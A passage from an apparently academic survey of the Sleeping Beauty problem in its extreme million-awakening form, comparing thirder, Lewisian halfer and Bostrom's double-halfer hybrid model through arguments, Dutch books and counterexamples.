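½(1 − x)² + ½ × (1/1,000,001) × x²

which is smallest at x = 1,000,001/1,000,002. The formula shows where the confidence comes from. If the coin lands heads, Monday is her whole record, but if it lands tails, a bad mistake on Monday hardly affects the average. She can afford to be almost certain of heads because being wrong costs her so little. That is an odd reason to believe something about a coin.

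Schwarz agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3 (1/1,000,002 in the extreme case). But he thinks that what she should believe also depends on what she believed before, and that the threat of memory loss makes it impossible for her to be ideally rational. He is therefore untroubled that a bookmaker can exploit halfers, and he describes a way to exploit thirders too. On Sunday, in the original experiment, Beauty accepts a deal that pays her $8 on heads and costs her $7 on tails. On waking she accepts another that costs her $9 on heads and pays her $6 on tails, once only, provided she accepts it at every awakening. She loses $1 either way. A thirder who uses causal decision theory will accept the second deal only if she is at least 3/4 confident that, if the coin landed tails, she also accepts it at the other awakening.

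In a footnote, Schwarz adds that his standard does not support halfing in Beauty the High Roller, where he thinks halfing would be a problem. He gives no calculation. Beauty wakes once after ten heads and 1,000,001 times otherwise, so averaging still seems to give her 99.9 per cent credence in ten heads when she learns that it is Monday, and it is hard to see how he avoids this result.

Schwarz's *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem* also discusses a puzzle, which it credits to Kenny Easwaran, about what Beauty should think when the experiment is over. If her awakenings are like Fred's copies, every tails awakening except the last ends without a successor. When she wakes after the experiment, her credence in heads should then be 2/3 in the original problem and 1,000,001/1,000,002 with Bostrom's numbers. Schwarz thinks the comparison with Fred fails here and that the answer is probably 1/2.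 He can derive 1/2 with evidential decision theory but is not sure how to do so with causal decision theory.

### Days that should not matter

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, tests the averaging rule on a case modelled on Bostrom's. If the coin lands tails, the researchers wake Beauty on a round million days and erase her memory each time, but from the third day on they tell her the date as soon as she wakes. When she wakes and hears no date, she knows that it is Monday or Tuesday, just as in the original problem. Schwarz's rule still divides the weight for tails among all million days. Monday and Tuesday together get one millionth, against 1/2 for heads, so

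P(heads) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.999998

Once Beauty learns that it is Monday, she is almost certain of heads. She knows that it is not one of the later days, yet her credence still depends on how many of those days she would be woken on if the coin landed tails.

Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over awakenings that Beauty cannot tell apart. This restores her credence to 1/2 on waking. The repair makes no difference in Extreme Sleeping Beauty, where she cannot tell any of the awakenings apart, so a Lewisian who adopts it still has a credence of 1,000,001/1,000,002 in heads on learning it is Monday.

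But a small change to Bostrom's case is a problem for the repaired rule. Suppose the researchers tell Beauty the date as soon as she wakes. She can then distinguish Monday from every other day, so there is nothing to average over. On Monday, H1 and T1 get equal weight, and her credence in heads is 1/2. If the researchers wait a minute before telling her it is Monday, her credence becomes 1,000,001/1,000,002, and it is hard to believe that a minute's delay could matter so much.

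Ackermans raises a related problem. If accuracy is what matters, Beauty should also care how accurate she will be after she hears the day. In the original problem, if she gives equal weight to her accuracy before and after hearing the day, and measures errors by their squares, her best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42, so she is no longer a halfer. She also gives about 0.33 to T1 and 0.24 to T2, which violates the indifference principle.

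### Waking from a dream

Ackermans's main argument against Lewis starts from Lewis's own principles. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on Monday and another early on Tuesday, however the coin lands, and that in each dream her last memories are of Sunday. She can reason as well as when she is awake. The only relevant thing she doesn't yet know is whether the researchers will wake her today. Since Lewis holds that waking is irrelevant to the coin, he should agree that her credence in heads during the dream is 1/2.

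The dreamer does not know the day, though, and she has to allow that it may be Tuesday with the coin on heads, in which case nobody will wake her. Her credence in "heads and Monday" is therefore some number h below 1/2. If the researchers do wake her, she rules out "heads and Tuesday", and her credence in heads becomes

h / (h + 1/2)

which is less than 1/2. If she thought the two days equally likely, h is 1/4 and the result is 1/3.

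Ackermans works with two days, but the argument can be extended to Bostrom's numbers. Let Beauty dream on all 1,000,001 days, whatever the coin shows, and let the drug erase each dream before the next. While dreaming, she gives 1/2 to heads and 1/2,000,002 to "heads and Monday". Waking rules out a million possibilities in which the coin landed heads and it is a later day, so her credence in heads becomes

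(1/2,000,002) / (1/2,000,002 + 1/2) = 1/1,000,002

Hearing that it is Monday then returns Beauty's credence in heads to 1/2. She has reached the thirder's credences using only the indifference principle, conditionalization and Lewis's claim that irrelevant news doesn't change credences.

A halfer could insist that the dreamer should be certain it is Monday. Hearing the day later would then tell her nothing new, and the Lewisian's second number would disappear. Another reply is that Beauty may conditionalize on waking only if she could also have learned the opposite, and she cannot learn that she will sleep through the day. Ackermans answers with a counterexample. You have no idea which day of June it is, and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads and today is not June 1, you will die in five seconds. If you survive, you should be fairly sure of tails (30/31), although you could never have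 learned that you were dead.

The argument also depends on whether Beauty's memory is erased after heads. In Schwarz's version, the researchers erase it only if the coin lands tails, so a dreamer on Tuesday after heads would remember Monday, and the argument fails. The argument does apply to Bostrom's version, where Beauty takes the drug on Monday however the coin lands.

The Lewisian's best reply is probably that the original Beauty does not dream. The dreams give her conscious episodes on the later days even if the coin lands heads. Ackermans responds that remembering a dream is no evidence about the coin, so a Beauty who dreamed and one who didn't have the same relevant evidence when they wake. Schwarz can accept that, because he denies that evidence alone settles what to believe. The repaired averaging rule yields a credence in heads of 1/3 with dreams and 1/2 without. That difference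 may be tolerable with two awakenings, but with Bostrom's numbers, a dream that Beauty knows to be irrelevant lowers her credence in heads from one half to one in a million.

In *Too clever by halving*, Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024) argue for the thirder's answer without appealing to dreams. In their version, if the coin lands heads, a second coin toss determines whether Beauty's one awakening is on Monday or Tuesday. Suppose she learns on waking that it is Monday. This rules out heads with a Tuesday awakening, which had probability 1/4, and leaves 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. The same goes for Tuesday. Since her credence should be 1/3 whichever day she learns it is, they conclude that it should be 1/3 before she learns the day.

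With 1,000,001 days and a single heads awakening on a random one of them, as in Zuboff's unpublished examples, the answer is a credence in heads of 1/1,000,002. A Lewisian can avoid this answer by rejecting the first step. On waking, she spreads her 1/2 for heads evenly over the days, and does the same with her 1/2 for tails, so learning the date leaves her credence in heads at 1/2. But then she must hold that being awake on day 400,000 gives her no reason at all to favour tails, even though it was certain to happen if the coin landed tails and had about a one-in-a-million chance if it landed heads.

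## Bostrom's hybrid model: one half before and after learning the day

In Bostrom's model, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes and stays 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. He calls this a *hybrid model* because it agrees with Lewis on the first credence and with Elga on the second. On waking, Beauty has the same credences as a Lewisian halfer, with 1/2 in the heads awakening and 1/2,000,002 in each tails awakening. Lewis would then have her become nearly certain of heads on learning that it is Monday. Bostrom avoids this by arguing that the usual way of conditionalizing leaves something out.

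Bostrom picks each credence to avoid a result he finds absurd. If Beauty keeps her credence at 1/2 on waking, she does not follow the Presumptuous Philosopher in favouring hypotheses merely because they contain many awakenings. She also turns down the High Roller's bet if her credence is still 1/2 after she learns it is Monday.

### Why the informed Beauty counts as someone new

Bostrom counts five agent-parts in the original problem if the researchers tell Beauty on Monday what day it is. Three do not know the day: h1 after heads, and t1 and t2 after tails. The other two, h1m and t1m, know it is Monday. Extreme Sleeping Beauty has 1,000,004 agent-parts, and only two of them know it is Monday.

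Before the news, Beauty's credence in heads, given that she is h1 or t1, is 1,000,001/1,000,002. But neither h1 nor t1 knows the day, so once Beauty knows it she can be sure that she is neither. What she learns is that she is h1m or t1m. To conditionalize on that, she would need her earlier credence in heads given that she is h1m or t1m:

P(heads and (h1m or t1m)) / P(h1m or t1m) = 0/0

Before Beauty learns the day, she gives zero credence to being someone who knows that it is Monday, so the ratio is undefined. Bostrom concludes that after she learns that it is Monday, she can set her credence in heads at 1/2 without contradicting her earlier beliefs.

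He then generalizes. Suppose an agent learns E, and call the agent-part before the news α− and the one after it α+. Conditionalization in its usual form works only if

P(X given E and "I am α−") = P⁺(X given E and "I am α+")

where P⁺ stands for the credences after the news. Normally the change from α− to α+ has no bearing on X, and people can safely ignore it. Bostrom thinks Sleeping Beauty is an exception.

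This makes the two credences compatible, but 1/10 on Monday would be just as compatible with 1/2 on waking, because the argument removes a constraint without replacing it. Bradley objects that Bostrom has no principle for relating earlier beliefs to later ones and chooses whichever answer avoids trouble in each case. The change of agent-part also happens whenever anyone learns anything. A doctor who reads a test result becomes someone who knows the result, and nobody thinks this frees the doctor to ignore what the test was supposed to show. Bradley argues that learning the day could affect Beauty's credence about the coin only if she were more likely to learn it after one result than after the other. But the researchers tell her on Monday in either case. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, puts the rival views in a common mathematical framework and likewise finds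 that double halfers have to redefine conditional probability.

Beauty can also get around the undefined ratio. She cannot be h1m while she is ignorant of the day, but she can wonder whether someone is about to tell her that it is Monday. She gives this a credence of slightly more than 1/2, and conditional on it, she is almost certain of heads. Yet once she is told, her credence in heads is 1/2. One critic of the model treats this as a disagreement between two people. The informed Beauty must think that the ignorant one was wrong about what the news would show, although both started with the same assumptions and are thinking about the same coin. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who share their priors and know each other's conclusions cannot disagree. His theorem does not apply directly to people in different positions, but here each knows exactly how the positions are related. The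 informed Beauty does know something extra, but the ignorant one had already considered what to think if it were true.

### Repeating the experiment

Bostrom accepts the thirder's long-run frequency argument when the researchers actually repeat the experiment. In his first case, which has no coin, Beauty lives for three thousand weeks and wakes once in odd-numbered weeks and twice in even-numbered ones, with the usual drug. A third of her awakenings are in odd weeks, so on waking, her credence that the week is odd should be 1/3. This rises to 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, because every week has one Monday awakening. All these awakenings belong to the same course of events, so the indifference principle alone gives both answers.

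Now let a coin decide each week, and run the experiment twice, with Beauty unable to tell which run she is in. There are four possible outcomes, each with probability 1/4. Bostrom divides each 1/4 equally among the awakenings in that outcome and adds up the shares that fall in heads runs. The same method works when each tails toss leads to 1,000,001 awakenings:

| Tosses | Original: awakenings | Original: credence in "this run is heads" | Extreme: awakenings | Extreme: credence in "this run is heads" |
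|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 |
| heads, tails | 3 | 1/12 | 1,000,002 | 1/4,000,008 |
| tails, heads | 3 | 1/12 | 1,000,002 | 1/4,000,008 |
| tails, tails | 4 | 0 | 2,000,002 | 0 |
| Total | | 5/12 | | about 1/4 |

When Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads becomes 1/2 in both versions. Each of the four outcomes contains two agent-parts who know that it is Monday, one in each run, and half of these eight agent-parts are in heads runs. Ordinary conditionalization would have given 10/17 in the original version.

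With two awakenings on tails, the credence in heads on waking falls from 1/2 towards 1/3 as the number of runs grows, and Bostrom considers the gradual change an advantage of the model. With a million awakenings, the credence falls much more steeply. A single tails toss produces so many awakenings that heads runs make up a significant share of the total only if every toss lands heads, so for a small number of runs N, the credence is close to (1/2)^N. It is about 1/1,024 with ten runs and about two in a million with twenty, and further runs bring it down to the thirder's 1/1,000,002.

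Bostrom thinks Beauty's credence about this week's coin should depend on what happens in other weeks, because he distinguishes between actual and merely possible agent-parts. In a single run, either all of her actual awakenings follow heads or none of them do, so someone who counts 1,000,002 equally likely awakenings is counting some that never happen. With many runs, heads awakenings and tails awakenings both actually occur, and Beauty knows roughly what proportion follow heads. This explains the answer for ten runs. She is 99.9 per cent sure that at least one toss landed tails, and if one did, nearly all her awakenings follow tails.

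The problem arises when Beauty learns which run she is in. Suppose the researchers tell her the run number at each awakening, and this time it is three of ten. By symmetry, the run number should be no evidence about how its coin landed, so conditionalization would leave her credence at about 1/1,024. But agent-parts who know that it is run three exist in every outcome, so Bostrom's method sets her credence back to the prior chance of that one toss, 1/2. The same would happen with any other number, so she knows before she is told that the answer will raise her credence from 1/1,024 to 1/2.

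The method has a similar effect on ordinary evidence. It keeps the prior odds of every course of events in which at least one agent-part has Beauty's present evidence, however rare such agent-parts are. In effect, it replaces "I observe this" with "somebody observes this". In other work Bostrom rejects this reasoning because it would make science impossible. In a large enough universe, somebody with a faulty instrument will get almost any reading, whichever theory is true, so the fact that somebody got it supports no theory. His remedy is to reason as if one were a random member of a wider class, which includes observers who see something else. But suppose Beauty's class includes all her agent-parts in the experiment. If the coin landed heads, half of them know that it is Monday, but if it landed tails, only one in 1,000,002 does. Learning that it is Monday therefore makes her almost certain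 of heads again. Bostrom also allows people to use different classes at different times, but he would need a reason for Beauty to switch here to the narrower class of agent-parts who share her present evidence.

### Beauty and the Bookie

Bostrom describes a Dutch book against the hybrid model, which he credits to an anonymous referee. The bookie sleeps when Beauty sleeps and takes the same drug, so he never knows more than she does. At each awakening in the original experiment, before they know the day, he offers her a bet that pays her $10 on heads and costs her $20 on tails, and is void unless it is Monday. Her credences in "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" are 1/2 and 1/4, so the bet seems fair. Once they both learn that it is Monday, he offers her an even bet of $15 on tails, which also seems fair. She loses $5 however the coin lands.

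With a million extra awakenings, her credence in "tails and Monday" is only 1/2,000,002, so she will risk far more on it. A bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $10,000,010 on tails now seems fair:

1/2 × $10 − 1/2,000,002 × $10,000,010 = $5 − $5 = 0

The bookie follows it on Monday with an even bet of $5,000,010 on tails.

| | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, heads | +$10 | −$15 | −$5 |
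| Original, tails | −$20 | +$15 | −$5 |
| Extreme, heads | +$10 | −$5,000,010 | −$5,000,000 |
| Extreme, tails | −$10,000,010 | +$5,000,010 | −$5,000,000 |

Bostrom replies that Beauty should refuse the first bet, even though it matches her credences. The bookie does not know the day, so he has to offer the bet at every awakening, which means he offers it more times if the coin lands tails. Bostrom compares this to a bet about the trillionth digit of π. You are 90 per cent sure that the digit is not 7, and a stranger offers you a bet on that at even odds. But if the digit is 7, you must make the same losing bet a hundred times. You should refuse, though you are still 90 per cent sure the digit is not 7. Beauty can likewise refuse some bets to limit the damage her memory loss might do.

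The critic mentioned earlier points out that the stranger's extra bets cost money, while Beauty's are void. If the stranger cancelled all but one of the hundred bets, the remaining bet would be a good one again. Bostrom admits that no money changes hands on the later days but insists that the offers are essential, since otherwise the bookie would know something Beauty does not. That explains why the bookie has to make the offers, but not why Beauty should care how many there are.

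A better reply uses Bostrom's assumption that Beauty will make the same choice at every awakening. If she is an evidential decision theorist, accepting the bet now is a sign that she also accepts it on Monday, even if today is a later day and the bet is void. She therefore expects to lose $10,000,010 on tails. With a credence of 1/2 in heads, her expected loss is $5,000,000, so she refuses. A hybrid Beauty who uses causal decision theory cannot use this reply.

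Bradley gives another Dutch book for the original problem, with no sleep or memory loss between the bets. On waking, Beauty bets £1 at even odds that it is Monday. She also accepts a bet that wins her £18 on heads and costs her £24 on tails, void unless it is Monday. If she then hears that it is Monday, she bets £21 on tails at even odds. She loses £2 if it is Monday, however the coin lands, and £1 if it is Tuesday. Bostrom can hardly attribute the loss to the drug, because it happens within a single day. A Beauty who follows evidential decision theory can still avoid the loss by refusing the £18 bet, so both Dutch books depend on her decision theory as well as her credences.

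### Other routes to the same answers

Several double halfers give an explicit rule for changing beliefs, which Bostrom does not. Christopher Meacham's *compartmentalized conditionalization* keeps the credence for each course of events separate. Bradley explains that when Beauty rules out the later days, all their credence goes to "tails and Monday" and none to heads.

Cozic's *Imaging and Sleeping Beauty* replaces conditionalization with *imaging*, a rule Lewis introduced in work on conditional statements. Imaging moves the credence of each excluded possibility to the most similar one that remains. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, the remaining possibility most like "tails and a later day" is "tails and Monday", so the credence from all million later days moves there and her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

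Cozic uses a fruit basket to show when imaging is appropriate. The basket contains an apple, a banana or both, and you give each possibility 1/3. If you learn that there is no banana in it, you should be certain that there is an apple. But if you learn that somebody has taken out any banana there was, the basket may now be empty. Imaging gives 2/3 to a lone apple and 1/3 to an empty basket, which is right because the contents may have changed. Cozic admits that nothing changes between Beauty's waking and her hearing the day, and that his argument fails if the news only refines what she already knew. He defends it with a basket from which somebody has removed any bananas and coconuts. You hear about the bananas first, and imaging still seems right when you hear about the coconuts later. But removing a coconut changes what is in the basket, and no similar event changes a later day into Monday.

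Joel Pust argues that nobody can conditionalize on evidence like "today is Monday", because such a claim can be considered only at the time it is about, so Beauty had no earlier credence in the claim she now learns. Ackermans answers that "today" refers to a whole day, so the claim is the same before and after the researchers speak. Even if the claim did change, people would still need some way to carry their beliefs from one minute to the next. Suppose you have no idea what day it is, and your grocer closes only on Mondays. You should be 6/7 confident that the shop is open, and if you then learn that it is Monday or Tuesday, you should drop to 1/2. A rule that permits this also permits Beauty to conditionalize. The same reply works against Bostrom, since Beauty can treat the news as being about the day, not about which agent-part she is.

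*Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, by Builes, defends the principle that Bostrom's account most needs: what a person should believe now does not depend directly on what she believed earlier. Her past self has no more authority than a stranger. On this view, Beauty should care only about the accuracy of her present time-slice. When she wakes, she averages over the slices she might be, which gives heads a credence of 1/2. Once she knows it is Monday, she could be only one slice on heads and one on tails, so her credence is again 1/2. Schwarz averages over the whole experiment, whereas Builes ignores the million awakenings that Beauty knows are not this one.

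The view also has a general method, which Rachael Briggs named the *Halfer Rule*. Beauty rules out every course of events incompatible with her present evidence and keeps the prior odds among the rest. Builes notes that Meacham's rule is equivalent.

### Two coins and a million rooms

Bradley tests Meacham's rule by varying the rooms. On heads, a second coin decides whether Beauty wakes in a white room or a black one. On tails, she wakes in a white room on one day and a black room on the other. When she opens her eyes and sees white, she rules out half the heads possibilities but not tails, so her credence in heads drops to 1/3. Seeing black has the same effect. With Bostrom's numbers, there could be 1,000,001 numbered rooms. On heads, Beauty wakes in one of them at random, and on tails she wakes in all of them, one a day. With her eyes closed, she thinks heads and tails equally likely, but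 seeing any room number lowers her credence in heads to the thirder's 1/1,000,002.

*A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) describes a case in which the number of awakenings does not vary. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday whatever happens, with the usual drug. The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and show her one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, but she cannot tell which is which. Suppose she sees heads. The probability that the two coins match is surely still 1/2, since the coins are independent. But the Halfer Rule excludes only "both tails" and leaves three equally likely outcomes, of which only one is a match, so it gives 1/3. It also gives 1/3 if she sees tails. If the researchers then tell her the day, two outcomes remain and she returns to 1/2, whichever day it is. She foresees both changes, and she is not drugged between seeing the coin and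 learning the day.

Conitzer suggests that a halfer could treat the present awakening as a random draw from the awakenings that actually occur. Seeing heads is then twice as likely under "both heads" as under either mixed outcome, so the answer is 1/2. This doesn't help a double halfer, because Bradley defends Lewis's near-certainty by treating Monday as a random draw.

Conitzer does not name Bostrom, and Bostrom never states the Halfer Rule, but his calculation for two runs follows it. The same calculation gives 1/3 for the two coins. Bostrom could reject the general method and defend only his answers about Beauty, but the hybrid model would then consist of little more than two numbers.

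A case by Michael Titelbaum causes trouble even without a rule for changing beliefs. The researchers toss a fair coin every evening, but only Monday's toss affects when Beauty wakes. How confident should she be, on waking, that *today's* coin will land heads? If Monday's coin lands heads, today must be Monday, so today's coin lands heads. If Monday's coin lands tails, today may be a later day, when the chance is even. With two days, a halfer's credence in heads for today's coin is 5/8. With 1,000,001 days it is

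1/2 + 1/2 × 1,000,000/1,000,001 × 1/2 ≈ 3/4

although Beauty could be holding the coin in her hand.

Pust replies in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment* that two inferences from known chances conflict. The chance that a fair toss lands heads supports 1/2, while the chances of the different ways the experiment could go support 5/8. Neither inference relies on more specific information than the other, so the chances alone do not justify either answer. Ackermans (2025) responds in *A double-halfer embarrassment* that only the inference to 5/8 is faulty. Beauty can infer from being awake that it is Monday or that Monday's coin landed tails, which is evidence about Monday's coin but not about today's. Halfers will deny that it is evidence about either coin. But a double halfer knows that her credence in heads for today's coin will be 1/2 once she learns the day, whichever day it is. That makes 3/4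 an awkward answer for Bostrom, who rejected Lewis's view because it made Beauty too sure how an untossed coin would land.
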